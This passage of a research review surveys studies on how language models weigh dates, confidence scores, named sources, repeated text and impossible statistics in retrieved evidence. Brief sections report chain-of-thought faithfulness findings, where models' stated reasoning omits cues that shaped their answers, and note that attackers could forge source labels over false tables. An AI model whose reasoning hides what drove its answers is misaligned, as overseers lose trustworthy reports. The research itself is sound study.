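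When the researchers replaced their own validity periods with those from Wikidata, a public database, the gain was 0.080 instead of 0.235. They attribute the difference to Wikidata's coarser dates.

TimeQA used the same date fields, but its questions require the model to follow several dated facts through Wikipedia paragraphs. Dated records scored 0.045 below plain passages. Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret this as a reversal, in which dates help a model pick out one record but not understand a passage. However, records with blank fields already scored 0.035 below plain passages, so the dates themselves account for only 0.010 of the loss. The baseline was also just 0.188, so the models did poorly on these questions in every format. Dates therefore failed to help on TimeQA, but the evidence that they did harm is weak.

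A validity period also affects a model's answers more than an ordinary date does. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 50 cases in which an official source shows when an earlier recommendation stopped applying. They gave models the old document and varied only the date at which the question was to be answered, setting it before or after the recommendation stopped applying. With dates alone, the models' answers changed little. If the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller versions of both models improved less.

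They also patched the models' internal state at the position of the evaluation date. Copying that state from the "still valid" prompt into the "out of date" prompt moved Qwen's preference towards the old answer by 23.08 logits. The same patch at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, moved it by 0.04 logits. The stated period therefore affected the answer and wasn't just something the model could repeat.

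### Dates that mislead

Models can also rely on a date that is irrelevant to the question. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer revision of a Wikipedia page. Each came with its revision date and a collection date, which records when a system obtained the text. In one example, the older revision lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris at the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one at the Boston Bruins. The models had to name his team on 16 July 2025. In one condition, the newer revision has the collection date 16 July and the older one 17 July. The other condition swaps these two dates and changes nothing else, so the correct answer is the Bruins in both.

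On 595 pages, labelling the older revision with the question's date lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. Answers matching the older revision rose by nearly as much, so the outdated fact replaced most of the lost correct answers. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points with a prompt instruction not to select by collection time. Swapping dates that were both months after the question changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points, which suggests that the models favor a revision whose date closely matches the question's.

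The newest models did much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the 128 pages, at both high and low reasoning effort. Reasoning cut Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points, but reasoning alone doesn't explain the newest models' results, since Nemotron-3-Nano, also a reasoning model, lost 51.8.

Oh and colleagues also compared including collection-date fields that read "unknown" with leaving those fields out. Two of the five open-weight models did worse with the "unknown" fields and their accompanying explanation. An empty field may therefore have an effect of its own, so the blank-field records in the five-version experiment are not a pure test of format.

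When dates are reliable, software can compare them before the model sees anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues built NuggetIndex to discard every fact whose interval doesn't include the date of the question, and report a gain of 9.1 points in temporal correctness. For questions about the earlier date, Oh and colleagues had a program pick the latest revision available at that date, which scored 15.0 to 30.9 points higher than showing the models both revisions. Both methods will remove the right passage if they filter by wrong dates. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking passages partly by date reduced errors from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate, but could favour the outdated document when the dates were wrong.

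### Confidence scores and the gap between use and accuracy

Zerhoudi and colleagues classified mentions of metadata in the chain of thought to see which metadata the models used. They did this first under the ordinary prompt and then under one that told the model to weigh claims by confidence and cite each claim's source. The table covers 1,200 responses by GPT-4.1-mini to full records.

| Metadata | Mentioned under the ordinary prompt | Mentioned when prompted |
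|---|---|---|
| Validity dates | 50% | 50% |
| Confidence score | 14% | 70% |
| Conflict note | 15% | 18% |
| Source details | 0% | 3% |

The prompted uses of confidence were classified as correct in 94% of cases, yet the prompt lowered F1 by 0.192 on TempLAMA and by 0.032 on MuSiQue. The TempLAMA loss equals about 70% of what GPT-4.1-mini had gained from full records.

In the Manning question, for example, one record placed him at the Indianapolis Colts, with a confidence of 0.9 and validity from 2010. Another placed him at the Denver Broncos, with a lower confidence and validity from 2012. The prompted model followed the instruction, which misled it into choosing the Colts. A high score may be a sound estimate that a fact was recorded correctly, but it doesn't measure whether the fact still held in 2012.

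The prompt asked for several things at once, so the whole drop in performance can't be attributed to the confidence scores. Under the ordinary prompt, adding the scores and conflict notes changed the TempLAMA result by −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that confidence scores do harm therefore comes from tests where the prompt told the model to act on them.

In another test, on 3,000 questions, Zerhoudi and colleagues inverted every confidence score, so that reliable facts scored low and doubtful ones scored high. Accuracy did not change, and they conclude that models do not reason about the scores. That is plausible when a model isn't told to weigh the scores, since GPT-4.1-mini mentioned confidence in only 14% of responses. It is less plausible when a model is told to weigh them, because the higher score decided the answer in the Manning example. Average accuracy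 could also have stayed the same because some answers became correct while others became wrong.

The paper suggests that different kinds of metadata compete for the model's attention, and that a score between 0 and 1 is so easy to process that it draws attention away from the dates. It presents this as a hypothesis and does not measure attention. Its table offers little support, since mentions of dates stayed at 50% even as mentions of confidence rose to 70%. A simpler explanation is that the model followed a bad rule, preferring the record with the higher score. That rule picks the wrong team even if the model has read both dates carefully.

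### An effect that no reasoning mentions

By contrast, full records with source details raised the MuSiQue score by 0.049, although 0% of responses mentioned those details. The full records also left out nugget_id, an internal identifier that was useless for answering. When Zerhoudi and colleagues separated the two changes, removing this field accounted for about 40% of the gain (0.020) and adding source details for about 60% (0.029).

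They hypothesize that credible source names make a model less inclined to abstain, so it draws on its parametric knowledge when the context is insufficient. This would fit the earlier finding that some models abstain less when given any passages, even insufficient ones. The gain would also come partly from the scoring method. Token F1 gives zero to both refusals and wrong answers, so guessing instead of refusing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately would test the hypothesis, as would replacing the source names with meaningless text of the same length.

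Whatever the reason the model never mentioned the source details, the ablation (removing one component at a time) showed that they had an effect. A developer who relied only on what the model said it used would have deleted them as unnecessary.

Other experiments have looked for cases where information influences a model's answer without being mentioned, and found them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, for example that the user is politically conservative. They selected the answers that followed the preference and checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. With identical wording, all 15 models recorded it less often when the clue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77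 percentage points. Agents often receive retrieved documents as tool results, so if a model rarely mentions a document's metadata, that may be partly because the metadata came from a tool.

An answer can match the user's preference by chance, so a single answer that leaves out the clue doesn't prove that the clue influenced it. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the clue. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compared answers with and without a stated preference and found that influences the reasoning didn't mention could still have very strong effects in individual cases. Each comparison had only about eight responses per condition, so some of those effects will be noise.

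How often a model is found to mention an input also depends on whether researchers read its reasoning or its final answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in 0.0% of its final answers.

### The processability hierarchy

Zerhoudi and colleagues propose a "processability hierarchy" to predict which metadata a model can use. The prediction depends on whether the operation the metadata requires is common in training text and whether a model needs that operation to predict the next token accurately.

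| | Needed for prediction | Not needed for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Common in training text | Used without prompting (validity dates) | Used only when prompted (confidence scores) |
| Rare in training text | Used unreliably (perhaps specialised unit conversion) | Not used even when prompted (source details) |

Comparing dates belongs in the first cell because a model has to do it to continue a sentence such as "In 2019, the president was". Numbers between 0 and 1 and source names are also common in training text, but predicting the next token seldom depends on preferring a claim rated 0.9 to one rated 0.6, or on judging whether a source is reliable.

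The hierarchy predicts that models will use geographic proximity without prompting, because spatial reasoning is common and helps prediction. It also predicts that they will fail to use a label showing whether a study has passed peer review, even when told to. Both predictions could turn out false. Zerhoudi and colleagues present the hierarchy as a source of hypotheses. They derived it from observations about dates, confidence scores and sources, so those observations can't also confirm it.

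Results from the other model families fit the two ends of the scheme, dates and sources, better than the middle, confidence scores. Mentions of dates stayed between 50% and 55% and mentions of sources between 0% and 6%, but mentions of confidence ranged from 14% to 49%. Conflict notes don't clearly fit the scheme. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1-mini mentioned them about as often as confidence scores, but prompting barely raised that rate.

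A more serious problem is that the scheme sorts metadata by how often models mention it, so at most it predicts what a model will mention. It classes source details as unprocessable, yet they improved MuSiQue answers, and source names can have a strong effect when two facts conflict. Dates count as "directly processable", yet irrelevant collection dates shifted five models towards outdated answers.

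Ahmed and colleagues found that attention heads involved in applying validity dates also contributed to ordinary date comparisons and to decisions about non-temporal thresholds. If models compare dates and other quantities with partly the same components, the proposed difference between dates and scores may lie in recognising which comparison the question calls for, rather than in making the comparison. However, they did not test confidence scores, and their confirmation set had only ten items per model.

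Developers can also change the training that the hierarchy depends on. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that places each document's web address before its text during most of training. Afterwards, adding a suitable address to the prompt could steer the model's behaviour. Training with scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the model learned to group documents by source rather than to judge how reliable each source is. Comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with addresses and one without, would test the hierarchy more fairly than trying more types of metadata on models that are already trained.

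## Conflicting facts attributed to named sources

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, investigated whether language models consider where passages came from, as a careful reader would, when two contradict each other and neither is obviously wrong. They had GPT-4 generate contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected web pages arguing for each answer. They then gave a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage at a time, in both orders, and told it to answer from the text alone. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

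To find out what raises the win rate, they edited the "yes" passages and compared each edit with a control edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. In four of the five models (all but GPT-4), the win rate also rose strongly with the similarity between passage and question.

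Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore the signs of reliability that people look for. But ignoring a reference the model can't look up isn't clearly a mistake, because anyone can add a reference to a text. (The next section covers reports whose methods sound rigorous but can't be genuine.) The passages also had no web addresses or dates, so the experiment tested signs of reliability within the text, not how a model responds when told who the source is.

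### Invented sources for invented facts

Tests with real facts and sources are hard to interpret because a model may have learned the disputed fact, or associations with a particular newspaper or agency, during training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) avoided both problems by using fictional facts and sources. It took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities and changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth or a building's capacity, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Without sources, the 13 open-weight models tested chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so neither version had a clear advantage.

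The four types of source were government agencies (e.g. the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers (the Arvenholm Examiner), private persons (Matthew Chen) and social media users (@GrantedMortal7505). When asked to classify such names, the models identified the type correctly at least 98% of the time.

One pair describes Sarah Kim, a small business owner. The model sees two tables that are identical except for her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. A header above each table names its source. The model has to choose between the dates by answering A or B, and the researchers record the probabilities of these two letters, rescaled to add up to 1. Their measure of source preference is

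SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources),

where A is the answer given by the first source's table. "Preference" here means only this shift in probability.

Many models favour a table because of its position, so Schuster and colleagues showed the models every pair of tables in both orders. The probabilities below are made up to illustrate the calculation. The registry gives 1986 and a social media user gives 1987.

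| Order | P(1986) without sources | P(1986) with sources | SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry's table first | 0.70 | 0.82 | +0.12 |
| Registry's table second | 0.34 | 0.54 | +0.20 |

The average is +0.16, or 16 points in favour of the registry. The sources change the answer only in the second row, but the average includes both rows. Repeating this calculation over all 7,440 pairs gives a model's preference between two types of source.

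Sarah Kim doesn't exist, so neither date is true. The experiment can therefore measure a source's influence, but not whether following it makes answers more accurate.

### The ranking of sources

In the combined results of all 13 models, government ranked first, newspapers second, and private persons and social media users together at the bottom. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Each model's own preferences were consistent, so one that favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over persons also favoured government over persons. Agreement between models, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the answer symbols, reworded the instruction or removed its reference to sources.

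All 13 models also favoured a table with any named source over one marked "No source available". This result is less certain, because that phrase might make models less likely to favour a table. When Schuster and colleagues left it out and also stopped mentioning sources in the instruction, almost all models still favoured a table attributed to an institution over an unlabelled one, but less strongly. Attributing a table to an individual made only some models favour it.

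All the models also favoured more popular sources. They preferred newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with 5,000 or less, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check whether the models were just favouring the larger number, the researchers repeated the newspaper comparison with the word "circulation" replaced by "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. Differences among people had only weak effects, with most models slightly favouring women, older people and people with academic titles.

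The processability hierarchy from the previous section would not predict such effects. They probably appear here because only the source distinguishes Sarah Kim's two dates, whereas the retrieved records in the earlier experiment usually contained other grounds for an answer.

### Repetition against credibility

A source preference is useful only if it holds up when less credible sources are more numerous or more insistent. Probability theory gives a standard for how much extra support should count. Suppose that the two dates are equally likely beforehand, that the registry is right 95% of the time, and that a social media user is right 70% of the time. The odds in favour of the registry's date are then

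(0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 8 to 1.

If a second user independently supports the other date, we divide by 0.70 / 0.30 again, and the odds fall to about 3.5 to 1. If the first user only repeats the claim, that adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 8 to 1. The results are the same whether two users share one table or have one each.

Schuster and colleagues tested all three situations by setting a government source against social media users. The table compares the example's odds with how many points the 13 models' preferences changed on average.

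| Support for the social media date | Odds for the registry's date in the example | Average change in preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same user, table shown twice | 8 to 1 (unchanged) | 30.04 | Social media |
| Two users, one shared table | 3.5 to 1 | 6.17 | Government |
| Two users, one table each | 3.5 to 1 | 33.90 | Social media |

The models responded strongly to a second copy of the table, which should have changed nothing. Attributing that copy to a different user should have mattered, but it added only about 4 points to the average change. Most of the effect comes from seeing the same text again, but an experiment that tested only the last row would have suggested that models follow the majority.

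In most cases, the models also preferred an unattributed table shown twice to a table from a named source shown once. The effect of repetition was even stronger when neither table had a source, so naming a source does partly counteract it. Instructing the models to assess credibility and adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

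Removing duplicates from the input would solve the problem in this experiment, where the copies are exact. Copies on the web are harder to detect because many are rewritten and because similar reports may come from separate witnesses.

### Paraphrases and independent documents

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested how rewritten copies of a document affect a model's answers. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents, with no information about the documents' sources. Naphade first recorded each model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed it. In one condition, the documents were all different. In the other, they were paraphrases of a single document, written by another language model. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

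| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Naphade interprets this as a version of the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as more accurate if they have heard it before. The figures show that paraphrasing doesn't remove the effect of repetition, but they are weaker evidence that repetition is more persuasive than independent support. GroupQA has fewer than five documents on average for each side of a question, so the different documents may have run out before the paraphrases did. The paraphrases could also have been clearer or more direct than the original web text.

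The results with only one or two documents strengthen this doubt. Llama-3.1-70B already changed its answer more often there in the condition with different documents. A single document can't repeat anything, so any difference with one document has to come from the rewriting or the choice of document. These factors could also affect the comparison with more documents.

Models changed their answers less often when the context already contained disagreement. Naphade started with one document on each side and then added more to one side. Paraphrases had much less effect in this setup. In Llama-3.1-70B, adding distinct documents had more effect than adding paraphrases, although paraphrases could still have more effect in some smaller models. A search that deliberately fetches opposing documents may therefore offer some protection against repetition.

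### Training a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove the repetition effect through training. They made a trainable copy of Gemma-3-4B and kept the original fixed as its teacher. Each training example had two versions, one with each table shown once and one with a table repeated. The copy learned to reproduce the teacher's answer to the unrepeated version in both cases. If T is the teacher's distribution over the answers A and B, and S is the copy's, the training minimises

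0.2 × D(T_single ‖ S_single) + 0.8 × D(T_single ‖ S_repeated).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. The first term preserves the original source preferences. The second, weighted four times as heavily, penalises the copy when repetition moves its answer away from the teacher's answer to the unrepeated version.

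Training used newspapers and people as sources, while testing used government agencies and social media users, and the entities also differed. The researchers also prompted the model to consider credibility during testing, so the results below reflect both the training and the prompt.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before → after | Source preference, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
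| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The first row gives the paper's headline result, that the method reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the source preference. In the second row, it reduced the effect of repetition by 78.3%, but the preference for government sources, which it was meant to preserve, nearly tripled.

After the training, the effect of two users with a table each was closer to that of two users who shared a table. This made the model more consistent, but it may have done so by giving too little weight to a real second source, since the shared table had little effect on the original models. Testing this would require cases where the truth is known, so that a model can be scored on whether it follows several good but modest sources over one that is wrong.

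### Abstention and stated credibility

In the main experiment, models had to choose one of the two values. Without sources, nothing in the tables favours either value, so the right response is to decline. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models still answered when there were no sources, as with the incomplete contexts discussed earlier. Eight of the 13 gave the third option an average probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50% (59.4%).

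Naming the sources hardly changed the probability of abstaining in most models, even though it gives a model some reason to choose. The probability fell to 45.8% in Qwen2.5-32B but rose from 46.2% to 55.9% in Qwen2.5-14B. The ranking of sources stayed the same as before in 11 of the 13 models.

A model's stated preference between two sources can differ from the preference it shows when those sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues asked the 13 models questions such as "Who do you consider more trustworthy?", naming two sources but giving no disputed fact. They compared stated and measured preferences for 15 contrasts between sources in each model, for a total of 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the stated preference had the same direction as the one measured under conflict and was significantly stronger. In 38, about one in five, it had the opposite direction.

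The reported examples of such reversals involve weak preferences. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people over older ones when facts conflicted, but named the older people as more credible when asked. Models also agreed with each other more in their stated answers (a Kendall's W of 0.77) than in their behaviour (0.59). The stated answers may reflect a common view of credibility in the training text that has less effect when the task is to find a date in a table.

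Models' stated judgements about whole passages were even less reliable. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a passage was from 1 to 5, and the ratings had little relation to the passages' win rates. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one on 26% of questions. Random guessing among nine documents would be right about 11% of the time, so the model's answers were somewhat informative, but not enough to replace the deletion test. But the scoring is strict, because when several documents matter about equally, even a good estimate will often name the second most influential one and be marked wrong.

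### Sources that suit the statement

Other experiments show that a source's effect depends on the claim attributed to it, so the ranking from government down to social media does not mean that each type of source has a fixed amount of credibility.

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) took statements that sound profound but mean nothing and attributed them to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. On a seven-point credibility scale, people had rated the statements 4.34 when they were attributed to the scientist and 3.69 when they were attributed to the spiritual leader. Guan tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both answering as themselves and answering as one of the human participants. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and role, the models rated the spiritual leader higher, and in the other two the ratings were about equal. When Guan rewrote the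 statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models rated the scientist higher in ten of the twelve combinations. Most of the change came from lower ratings for the spiritual leader.

Each vocabulary had only two statements, so the reversal could depend on their wording. It still shows that labelling a statement as a scientist's does not give it a constant advantage in these models.

A second experiment gave the models better evidence of reliability than a title. It gave them the full record of two people in an invented village who had forecast the river level for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. Each person then endorsed explanations of village events, for example that a fever came from conditions in the goat pens or from spirits in the burial ground. In five of the six models, the better forecaster's endorsement raised belief in natural explanations by 18 to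 30 points more than the worse forecaster's did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was less than 6 points.

The spiritual explanations started near zero on a scale of 0 to 100, which could have hidden an effect, so Guan had the models answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist. This greatly raised belief in the spiritual explanations, but in four of the five models the forecaster's record still affected it less than it affected belief in natural explanations. In the fifth, Qwen3.5-27B, the gap disappeared. It is sensible to give a record weight only on related questions, but the models didn't do so consistently. For example, the river forecaster's record made a difference of 31.5 points in DeepSeek-V3 when Guan tested statements about God and the afterlife.

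Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a similar dependence on content for political arguments. It summarises a preregistered experiment, one whose design was registered in advance, with 2,976 ratings of argument strength between 0 and 1. These are GPT-6 Sol's average ratings of two arguments about AI policy, each attributed to an anti-war organisation and to a Republican student group:

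| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The two differences are 0.301 apart, so the effect of the name depends on the argument attributed to it. They would be equal if the model rated one group's arguments higher by a fixed amount. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, and its differences stayed within 0.05 of each other for every pair of sources and arguments tested. The cause is uncertain, because a low rating for a national-security argument attributed to CODEPINK could reflect either the group's credibility on the subject or doubt that the group made the argument.

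### When a source ought to matter

Loi argues that not all of these effects are bias and that models should not ignore sources completely, because readers can check some claims but have to take others on someone's word. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of its author, so the author's name should not affect the verdict. But a claim that the reader can't check is testimony, and its credibility depends partly on the speaker's expertise, access to the facts and reasons to mislead.

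Sarah Kim's date of birth is testimony in this sense. Neither table shows which date is right, and a civil registry is in a better position to know than an anonymous user. A model that ignored the registry's name would discard the only relevant evidence. The repetition effect is different, because copying a table doesn't make its testimony more reliable.

Many real questions involve both facts that readers have to take on trust and reasoning they can examine. For example, a web page on aspartame may report a measured cancer rate and then draw a conclusion from it. The source should affect confidence in the rate, but not the judgement of whether the conclusion follows.

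Loi also discusses sources that speak against their apparent interests. An environmental group that acknowledges a benefit of nuclear power may deserve more credence than a power company that claims the same benefit, but only if the group really made the statement and the statement really goes against its interests. In earlier exploratory runs by Loi, Claude Sonnet 4 applied this idea inconsistently. When an argument for Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing was attributed to a Social Democratic leader, the model lowered its rating from 0.65 to 0.60 because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another run, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to a politician known for fiscal conservatism, because his apparent change of mind made the case more convincing. Each change could be justified, but the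 model gave no rule for when such a mismatch should lower a rating and when it should raise it.

Loi's remedy is to ask separately whether the source really made the statement, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. The first question matters most for retrieved documents, because a source label is itself a claim that someone could have forged. In the Sarah Kim experiment, only the header connects a table to the registry. A model that relies on official names will also rely on one that an attacker has typed above a false table. The label therefore deserves weight only if the retrieval software attached it from its own record of where the text came from.

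Schuster and colleagues don't claim that their ranking is correct. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that outside interests can capture an institution and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

### Real sources with credibility ratings

Testing whether source information improves answers requires claims whose truth is known. For *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues collected 611 fact-checked claims for which a web search returned both supporting and opposing pages. For example, an Iranian news agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, while the BBC reported Pogba's denial. The researchers took credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets.

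They used these ratings in three ways. The first removed pages from low-credibility sources before the system selected passages. The second kept all the pages but added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score before ranking the passages. The third left the selection alone and put a description of the source next to each passage. The table shows results for two models. Macro-F1 weights performance on true and false claims equally.

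| Use of source ratings | Llama-3.1: accuracy | Llama-3.1: macro-F1 | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.36% | 66.13 | 77.58% | 70.82 |
| Removing pages | 71.52% | 66.28 | 77.74% | 70.98 |
| Ranking by relevance and credibility | 67.76% | 62.75 | 75.12% | 67.82 |
| Describing the source to the model | 73.16% | 67.96 | 79.87% | 73.06 |

Descriptions helped both models by about 2 points. Ranking by credibility made both worse, probably because a reputable page may say little about the claim. When the answering method stays the same, the largest gain in F1 for Llama-3.1 in Ge and colleagues' results is about 3 points (from 66.13 to 69.30), although they report a gain of 10. The 3-point gain required extra source descriptions written by a language model. When Llama-3.1 reasoned before answering, the expert ratings made almost no difference to its F1 (68.50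 without them and 68.32 with them).

The accuracy figures are misleadingly high because 486 of the 611 claims are false. A program that rejected every claim would be right 79.5% of the time, about as often as Mistral with source descriptions. Its macro-F1 would be much lower than Mistral's, because it would get every true claim wrong.

The descriptions written by a language model covered sources that the website had not rated, but they also made filtering riskier. With them, removing pages from sources judged unreliable lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy from 71.36% to 67.10%. Ge and colleagues suggest that such filters can remove evidence the model needs for comparison. Human ratings aren't an easy substitute, since the dataset's annotators rated as trustworthy 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable.

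## Reports with impossible statistics

A claim can look reliable because of who makes it, or because it comes with a method and statistics. Readers can sometimes check the statistics against each other. For example, a result can't be right if it is too precise for its small sample. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether language models make such checks when they combine conflicting estimates. They conclude that models can detect impossible statistics in a single claim, but don't use this ability when they weigh the claim against others.

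They ran over a million trials on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. All six are older than today's strongest models.

### One analyst against three other sources

Each trial presents a workplace message thread in which four sources estimate the same quantity, and ends with a request for the model's own best estimate. In the venture capital version, an investment team wants to know what share of customers a company called Aurex keeps. The four sources are a partner with a general impression, a bank's research, an analyst on the team and an executive at another company. In the marketing version, the quantity is the return on an advertising campaign, and in the public health version it is the share of a county's population that has an invented disease.

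Each source gives either a high or a low figure, so the analyst may have allies or stand alone. The main results come from threads where the analyst stands alone. The analyst is the focal source, the only one whose message comes in six versions. These are the versions for an estimate of 75%:

| Version | What the analyst reports besides the 75% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Only that it came from "my churn model" |
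| Method | 18 months of sales data, 2,400 accounts, a correction for multiple comparisons |
| Method and valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Method and impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and p = 0.0000001 |
| Jargon | A "heteroskedasticity adjustment" and other terms that don't suit the task |
| Jargon and statistics | The same, with R² = 0.89 |

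A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty that comes from using a sample. For a share p in a sample of n, it extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, that is 1.7 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The impossible interval is only 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would require a sample of about 8 million accounts.

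The flaws in the other two domains are harder to see. The marketing analyst ran an experiment with advertising in 7 of 14 regions. A permutation test compares the actual result with the results under every possible assignment, and there are 3,432 ways to choose 7 regions out of 14. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the advertising had no effect, therefore can't be below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the impossible version, it is 0.00003. In public health, the impossible version has a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, although measurement error should limit it to about 0.75 and the highest published values are about 0.87.

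### The Source Preference Index

Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus).

The focal value is the analyst's figure, and the consensus is the average of the other sources' figures. An index of 0 means the model kept to the consensus, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. A model that averaged all four sources would score 0.25.

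In one thread, the analyst reported 49% with an impossibly narrow interval, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but decided to give the analyst's work significant weight and estimate "around 52-55%". An estimate of 52% is (52 − 82) / (49 − 82) ≈ 0.91 of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure, and 55% is about 0.82 of the way.

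A high index isn't an error in itself. Aurex doesn't exist, so the experiment measures influence, not accuracy, as with Sarah Kim's date of birth. The other three sources describe no statistical method, and Pradhan and Goley agree that a sound method deserves weight. The failure they are looking for is a model giving the analyst extra credit for numbers that can't be right.

### How much impossible statistics add

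Averaged over models and domains, adding impossible statistics to a report with a method but no statistics increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. The table gives approximate index values, assuming that the published averages cover the same threads. The value for the method alone is derived from the 74% figure.

| Analyst's message | Average index when the analyst stands alone |
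|---|---|
| Bare claim | 0.110 |
| Method | 0.388 |
| Method and impossible statistics | 0.512 |
| Method and valid statistics | 0.555 |

Describing the method accounts for most of the increase. Valid statistics add about 0.17, and making them impossible takes away only about 0.04.

Jargon had little more influence than a bare claim, so technical language alone doesn't sway these models. However, the jargon versions also leave out details such as the 18 months of sales data, so the models may have responded to those omissions instead of recognising that the terms didn't fit. OLMo was also less resistant to jargon when Pradhan and Goley asked which source it would rely on most, choosing the analyst in 78% of threads with jargon and statistics, compared with 9% for a bare claim.

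The partner's seniority had no measurable effect on the index. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested responded to who a source was, but those models had no methods to compare. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018 on average. Opposite effects may have partly cancelled out in that average, since a disclosure about the analyst should lower the index and one about the bank should raise it.

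### Detection in isolation

Pradhan and Goley also gave each model the analyst's message without the thread and asked it, as a statistical reviewer, to look for statistical issues. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so counting objections would not show whether a model had found the specific flaw. The researchers instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each review identified it. Claude's classification matched human judgement in 95 of the 100 reviews checked.

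| Model | Impossible interval (venture capital) | Impossible p-value (marketing) | Excessive correlation (public health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 97% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% |

The models found the impossible interval almost every time. In one review, Opus calculated the standard error and the interval that 2,400 accounts would support, as above.

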